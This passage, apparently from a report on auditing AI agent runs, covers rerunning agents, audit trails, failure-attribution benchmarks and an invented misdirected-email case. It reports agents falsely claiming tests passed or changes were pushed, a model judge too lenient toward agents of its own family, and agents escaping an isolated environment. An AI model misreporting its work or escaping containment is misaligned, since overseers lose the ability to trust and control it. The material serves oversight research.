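| Runs of each agent | Standard error of the difference | Size of the improvement in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.95 points | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.71 points | 2.8 |

With one run each, the improvement is smaller than the standard error, so comparing a single pair of scores could easily fail to detect it or show the old agent ahead. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each. The calculation covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. A different set of tasks might favour the other agent no matter how often the company repeats the test.

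An average also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. In its training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks. If such an agent fails at a customer's task and then succeeds when an engineer reruns it, that success is very weak evidence that anyone has fixed the problem.

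### Does accountability require exact repetition?

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that outsiders need to be able to check, by exact repetition, that a huge model's declared inputs produce the declared result, because nobody can audit such a model by reading its weights. The check would be similar to *reproducible builds*, which free-software developers have long used so that anyone can turn the published source code into exactly the same program and confirm that nobody added anything.

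This argument is strongest for how a developer built a model, which is Hatta's main subject. A run is different because its effects leave their own evidence. If the bank's records show that the agent paid Maria €412 on 14 November, the payment happened, whether or not the agent would make it again. Also, 30 reruns without a double payment would not prove that the original double payment never happened, because an agent that pays twice in 9% of runs has about a 6% chance of completing 30 runs without paying twice.

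Whether somebody needs to repeat the run depends on the claim:

| Claim | Best evidence | Does repetition help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid Maria €412 | The bank's list of transactions | No |
| This model wrote the text in the log | A signed record, or an exact re-execution | Yes, if the auditor has the weights, the full input and deterministic serving |
| The agent makes the wrong payment in less than 1% of cases | Results from many comparable cases | Yes, it is essential |

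The last claim requires many runs. Even if every payment is correct, it takes 299 independent runs to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Running one case 299 times on a deterministic server with the same seed would be useless, because it would produce the same answer every time.

Exact repetition is most useful for checking the log. Dai and colleagues' altered harness could add a sentence that the model had never written. With deterministic serving, an auditor could run the same model on the same input and see whether the sentence appeared. A match would not prove that the call took place that day, but a mismatch would be good reason to investigate. Without deterministic serving, the auditor would find it harder to tell a forged sentence from ordinary variation in the model's output.

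Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference does harm because a model can give a range of answers, and someone who sees only one may miss rare but dangerous ones. They prefer *distributional reproducibility*, where the frequencies of different answers stay the same, and *semantic stability*, where the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes. They are right to warn against testing a single answer, but deterministic serving doesn't limit testers to one. CoRun, for example, supports random sampling with a recorded seed, so a tester can use 300 different seeds to look for rare answers, then repeat any one of them exactly.

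Many audits only need two results to agree in the respects that matter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* calls such results *process-equivalent*, and requires the company to decide which properties matter before the run. In its example, a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. Two runs produce different code, but the results are equivalent because both versions pass the same tests and leave the same interfaces unchanged. A third run fails the final check because its code uses a library that the company hasn't approved. The method depends on a good list of properties. If nobody specified whether the system should accept account numbers in lowercase letters, one approved version could accept a customer's number and another could reject it.

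### When running the agent again is unsafe

Strict replay has no outside effects, but re-execution repeats the agent's actions as well as its text. Running the hotel claim again with live credentials could pay Maria a second time. Rerunning an agent that deleted customer records could delete them again after somebody had restored them.

Some of these effects are reversible. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* points out that a database can undo an unfinished set of changes, but separate outside services usually have no shared way to do this. The company may then have to compensate, for instance by asking Maria to return the money. The harness has to block irreversible actions, such as emailing a bank statement to a stranger, before they happen.

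Incomplete records make re-execution especially risky. Syed and Silaghi describe a case in which a tool finishes its work but the database fails before it can store the result. Strict replay has nothing to return for that step, and the software can't determine whether repeating the action would duplicate its effects, so somebody has to check the receiving service before the step is run again.

A safer method is to run the model again but give it the recorded tool responses. This works until the model makes a tool call that isn't in the record. If the expense agent requests the exchange rate for 15 November, but the original run requested the rate for the 14th, the harness should stop and report the difference. If the harness supplied a made-up rate, the run could continue but would no longer be evidence about the original conditions.

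The other option is to repeat the run in an isolated copy of the system, with test accounts and no live credentials. The copy has to be secure, since the agents in the July incident got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It also has to resemble the real system closely enough to reproduce the problem. If a test bank always replies within a second, the agent will never encounter the timeout that led to the double payment.

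## Making the record usable by the people responsible

Suppose a company's AI support agent emails a customer's account file to the wrong person. Even with a complete, unaltered record of the run, the people who have to respond may struggle to find out what happened and what to do about it.

### Why a complete record can fail its readers

One problem is the length of the record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the average transcript had about 460 entries of all kinds.

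The entries are also spread across systems that use different identifiers. The harness files its steps under a run identifier, but the authorisation server may record only the token and the mail server only its own message number. Missing logs and clock differences make the entries harder to match, as *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes for the records of large online services.

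Some records lack the context a reader needs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that had kept only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those outputs alone.

Readers short of time take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) suggests that a better layout can save time. In its study, people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces of real coding sessions, averaging 44.0 seconds per question with a structured visual display and 99.7 seconds with the coding agent's own logs. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface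 designed to help people find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

### What three readers need

| | Operator during the run | Engineer after a failure | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to stop the agent or undo something | What to change | Whether the company followed its rules |
| Time available | Minutes | Hours or days | Often weeks |
| Needs first | What the agent is doing, what it can still reach and how to stop it | The model's full input at each step, exact versions and failed attempts | The rules, the approvals and original records from independent sources |
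| Can usually wait | Library versions | Proof that nobody altered the log | Most of the model's intermediate text |

An operator and an engineer may need different evidence about the same fault. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new release of a payment service gradually fills its memory. Payments slow down, the checkout software retries them, and the extra traffic makes the delay worse. Restarting the service may help for a while, but only restoring the previous release removes the cause. The operator only needs to know that memory is full to restart the service, while the engineer has to connect the problem to the release.

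A polished summary is less useful to an auditor. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat asking people as weak evidence that needs to be combined with inspecting records or redoing the work. The auditor's display therefore has to link to the original records. Dykstra recommends separate views for separate roles. These views should all use the same records, because otherwise the operator and the auditor could get conflicting accounts of the same run.

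### From raw events to a usable account

Turning the raw events into something these readers can use takes five steps:

1. Join the records. Software collects everything with the run's identifier. For a service that never received it, another shared value has to do, such as the token's identifier or the email's message number. A match based only on time is a guess, and the account should label it as one.
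2. Group the steps into phases, such as finding the customer, fetching the file and sending it. Refusals and retries should stay visible within their phase.
3. Show departures from the declared configuration, such as a tool version outside the permitted range or an action that broke a rule. Some differences are intentional, like the network address of a test system. Azarang warns that a comparison that doesn't separate these from the rest will raise a false alarm at every release.
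4. Link each claim to its evidence. "I emailed the file" needs a link to the mail server's record. Wang and colleagues use a "candidate" link where a source may have contributed to a claim but nobody has established that it supports it.
5. Mark what is unknown. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating observed facts, inferences with their uncertainty, and further checks that could decide between explanations. Dykstra similarly proposes a register of remaining unknowns. It is most useful if each entry names somebody who has to resolve it.

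Fixed rules can do the joining and most of the comparison with the declared configuration. Grouping steps and linking claims usually require interpretation, so developers are tempted to give that work to another model.

### LEDGER, a graph from claims to evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present software that does this for coding agents. It runs alongside an unmodified agent, in their prototype OpenAI's Codex, and builds a graph in three layers:

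| Layer | What it contains | How LEDGER builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls, results and times | Fixed rules, from a copy of the session's transcript |
| Evidence Nodes | One piece of work, such as a command with its output, or one object, such as a file or plot | A model reads the Trace Records |
| Workflow Nodes | A phase: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim | The same model groups the Evidence Nodes |

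Codex notifies LEDGER at certain points, such as before and after a tool call. These notifications can miss some tools, so LEDGER treats the transcript as authoritative. It also lists any transcript entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.

The model then adds labelled connections. A plan *frames* later work, a command *uses* one file and *produces* another, a result *informs* a decision, a change is *checked by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start from the agent's conclusion, follow the *supports* connections to a table or test, and open the original record behind it.

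Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions. In one, the agent cleaned a file of hourly air-quality measurements and reported when each pollutant peaked. The graph linked that report to its tables and plot, and those to the script that made them. It also showed that the script's first run had failed because an optional software package was missing, and that the agent had repaired the script and rerun it.

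In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. After its first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. Its closing message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see that the safeguard was added later and had its own test.

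These demonstrations, run by the developers, did not test whether reviewers find more mistakes with LEDGER or how often its connections are correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's part of the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the records visible so that people can check it. Reviewers can then check a connection that looks doubtful, but a missing one is harder to notice, since a reviewer who sees no failed test in the graph has little reason to search 460 entries for one.

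### How well models and people find the decisive mistake

An engineer usually wants to know where a run first went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test that involves reading the log of a failed run and naming the agent responsible and the step with the decisive mistake. It tried showing a language model the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published 148 large traces with human-labelled errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on TRAIL.

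Models have improved since then but are still unreliable. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 picked the right step in 45.2% of failed runs, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed about half. Those runs were short, with about nine steps each.

Mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. The decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. In one failure, a travel-planning agent mistook the price of one night's lodging for the price of two, and later checks corrected a different error but not this one. On a sample of 200 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17% of the time when it read the whole log. This rose to 30% with a method that first selects suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text and checks whether the error was already in an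 earlier instruction. None of the five models tested did better than 31.5%.

People also disagree about where a long run went wrong. When two of the annotators in this project independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators were computer science students, and experts settled the disagreements. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better agreement among its three annotators. Agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs of about 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

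This is difficult partly because "the decisive mistake" has no single meaning. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, a fact-checker, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would choose the made-up fact because they look for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, while Chen and colleagues would choose the missed check because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable. An engineer might sensibly fix both. A display that shows a few candidate steps with reasons is therefore more useful than one that shows a single step, particularly as the single answer is usually wrong on long runs.

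Diagnostic tools often get their high scores on tests with planted errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and character sequences in them. It found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of natural ones in a different collection. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that wording alone can reveal planted errors. In two agent systems, a program that read each step's reasoning separately found 95% to 100% of them. On one of these systems, Claude Sonnet 5 found only 57%, although it read the whole run. The ranking reversed on natural failures from another benchmark, where GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and a word-based program found 20.0%. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should ask whether its accuracy figure comes from planted or natural failures.

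Failures are also easier to locate when the record includes the agents' inputs. A model that could search complete traces found the right step in about 30% of Chen and colleagues' 220 failures. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Letting the method rerun the agent from suspicious steps raised the average only to 33.3%. Recording the inputs therefore helped more than rerunning the agent, which is a good reason to turn on the prompt recording that the OpenTelemetry conventions leave optional.

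### The agent's summary and another model's summary

Most people first read the message the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the harness's log of tool calls. The median message made four claims, and on average a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A summary has to omit some actions, or it would be as long as the log. But the summaries were hardly more complete in sessions that went well than in those where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete summary isn't a sign that something went wrong.

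The summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This comparison covers only the types of action and their order, so it doesn't prove that the summaries were false. From a summary alone, a model could reconstruct about a fifth of the log on average, counting actions by type. How much a summary revealed didn't depend on whether the agent had kept to its plan.

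Some of the agents' claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", if no action in the log verified it.

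Asking a second model to check the first is not a safe substitute. The same researchers used a Claude model to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims as supported and the researchers accepted only 36%, so the model was much too lenient. It came from the same family as the models behind most of the sessions. METR found a similar bias in the model that helped it analyse the July incident. The researchers' sample left out the easy claims, so their figures don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong in general.

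A model's summary can still be a good index to the record. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that explanations in a fixed structure did better in a human evaluation than those from a general-purpose model. Whatever the format, every sentence in a summary should link to a record that the summarising model did not write, and a sentence without such a link should count as unverified.

### Does a linked record show that an action was warranted?

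Azarang distinguishes traceability, which only establishes how things relate to each other, from *justifiability*, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the next step. Azarang argues that only a justifiability check can block that step.

Azarang applies this to the release of an AI system, for instance when a company moves it from testing to live use. The release is justifiable if four conditions hold:

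- The company deployed the same software package that it had tested.
- The model version, instructions, tools and settings were also the same.
- The test results came from that version and not an earlier one.
- Somebody entitled to approve the release approved that version, after the evidence existed.

Suppose a manager approves version 5 of the support agent based on a test report for version 4. The release record links to the approval and the report, so the release is traceable, but the evidence doesn't justify it.

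In the survey of 47 platforms discussed earlier, 13 of the 20 platforms for building and releasing ordinary software recorded approvals by default, compared with 8 of the 27 that serve models or agents. None of them checked whether the approval came after the evidence. A second measurement compared what 30 public software projects declared about their releases with what outsiders could verify. Fifteen used tools that produce signed statements about how a release was built, and outsiders could check seven of these. Five of the seven had done everything they declared, and the other two had published files without a signed statement that anyone could find. Most of the eight that outsiders could not check had published only source code on the page in question, so there was no finished program to check there.

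The best reply is that Azarang's conditions are links too. Each one compares identities, versions or times, so an audit trail that contained all of them would already let a reader refuse the release. Azarang accepts that the official definitions of traceability partly support this, since one of them covers each element's reason for existing. A release that meets all four conditions could still be unwise, because the approver might have approved it without reading anything or the tests might have been too easy. Azarang's check deliberately excludes these questions.

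The reply is right that justification doesn't need a wholly different kind of record. But linking records doesn't check them against a standard, so somebody has to decide beforehand which missing or mismatched links will block an action, and then enforce that decision. The measurements support only the narrower conclusion that many public records can't show whether a release was properly checked. They don't establish that many traceable releases were unjustified. The study also covered only ordinary software releases from 30 projects, so it has no data on whether agents' individual actions were warranted.

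### A complete audit of one wrong email

In this invented case, Tom, an employee, asks the support agent to send a customer called Ana Silva her account file. The company has five records of the run:

```text
MANIFEST
support-agent 2.1.0, model: example-model-latest
tools: contact-lookup 2.x, file-store 1.8.0, send-email 3.1.2
rule: send a customer's file only to the address on that
      customer's account

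RESOLVED CONFIGURATION, run r-7741
model: example-model-2026-10-02 (as returned by the provider)
tools: contact-lookup 2.4.0 (match: closest),
       file-store 1.8.0, send-email 3.1.2

CREDENTIAL RECORD, run r-7741
token t-58, subject: Tom, actor: support-agent
scopes: contacts.read, files.read, mail.send
valid until 10:30, presented in steps 2, 3 and 4

MAIL-SERVER RECEIPT
message m-530, to: anna.silva@example.net
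attachment digest: 8c1f
10:00:14 accepted by the recipient's mail server
```

The trace is the fifth record:

| Step | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02 | Tom writes "Send Ana Silva her account file" |
| 2 | 10:00:05 | `contact-lookup` searches for "Ana Silva" and returns customer 2290, Anna Silva, anna.silva@example.net |
| 3 | 10:00:08 | `file-store` returns the file of customer 1184, Ana Silva, digest 8c1f |
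| 4 | 10:00:12 | `send-email` addresses the file to anna.silva@example.net and returns "queued, m-530" |
| 5 | 10:00:15 | The agent reports "I've sent Ana her file" |

The receipt doesn't contain the run identifier, but the message number connects it to step 4. The five questions now have these answers:

- Which components executed? The trace shows calls to all three tools, and the resolved configuration gives their versions. The exact model is less certain, because the company has only the provider's word for it.
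- Under which assumptions? The agent treated Anna's entry as Ana's, although the customer numbers differed. The trace contains no step that compared them. It is unknown whether the model overlooked the difference or saw it and carried on.
- With which dependencies? The lookup relied on the customer database and on a setting that accepts the closest name. The manifest allowed any 2.x version and didn't mention the setting, so the developers may not have known about it. An engineer could run an earlier version on a copy of the database to find out whether the update introduced the problem.
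- With whose credentials? The agent used a token that let it act for Tom. The token allowed it to send email to any address, so the credential check had no reason to stop the message. Tom had asked for the file to go to Ana, and the records contain no permission to send it to Anna.
- With what consequences? Anna's mail server accepted a message whose attachment has the same digest as Ana's file. The file therefore left the company and reached another customer's mail provider. Nobody knows yet whether Anna has opened it.

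For the operator, all of this can be reduced to a few lines:

> Ana Silva's account file went to another customer, Anna Silva, at 10:00 (receipt m-530). The agent wrongly reported that Ana received it. We don't know whether Anna has opened the file. The agent can still send files until 10:30. The next steps are to revoke token t-58 now and then contact Anna.

The engineer would probably change the lookup to exact matches and make the harness compare customer numbers before it sends anything. The resolved configurations of other runs would show which had also loaded version 2.4.0 with the same setting. The auditor would look up the address on Ana's account in the customer database and, if it isn't Anna's, conclude that the agent broke the rule in the manifest.

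Suppose the company has lost the mail-server receipt. The first four answers stay the same, but the company can no longer answer the question about consequences. The trace shows only that the message entered a queue. A filter may then have blocked it, Anna's mail provider may have rejected it, or it may have reached her inbox. The agent's closing report doesn't help because it could be the same in all three cases. The company could ask Anna or her mail provider, but until it has an answer it should act as though she has the file.
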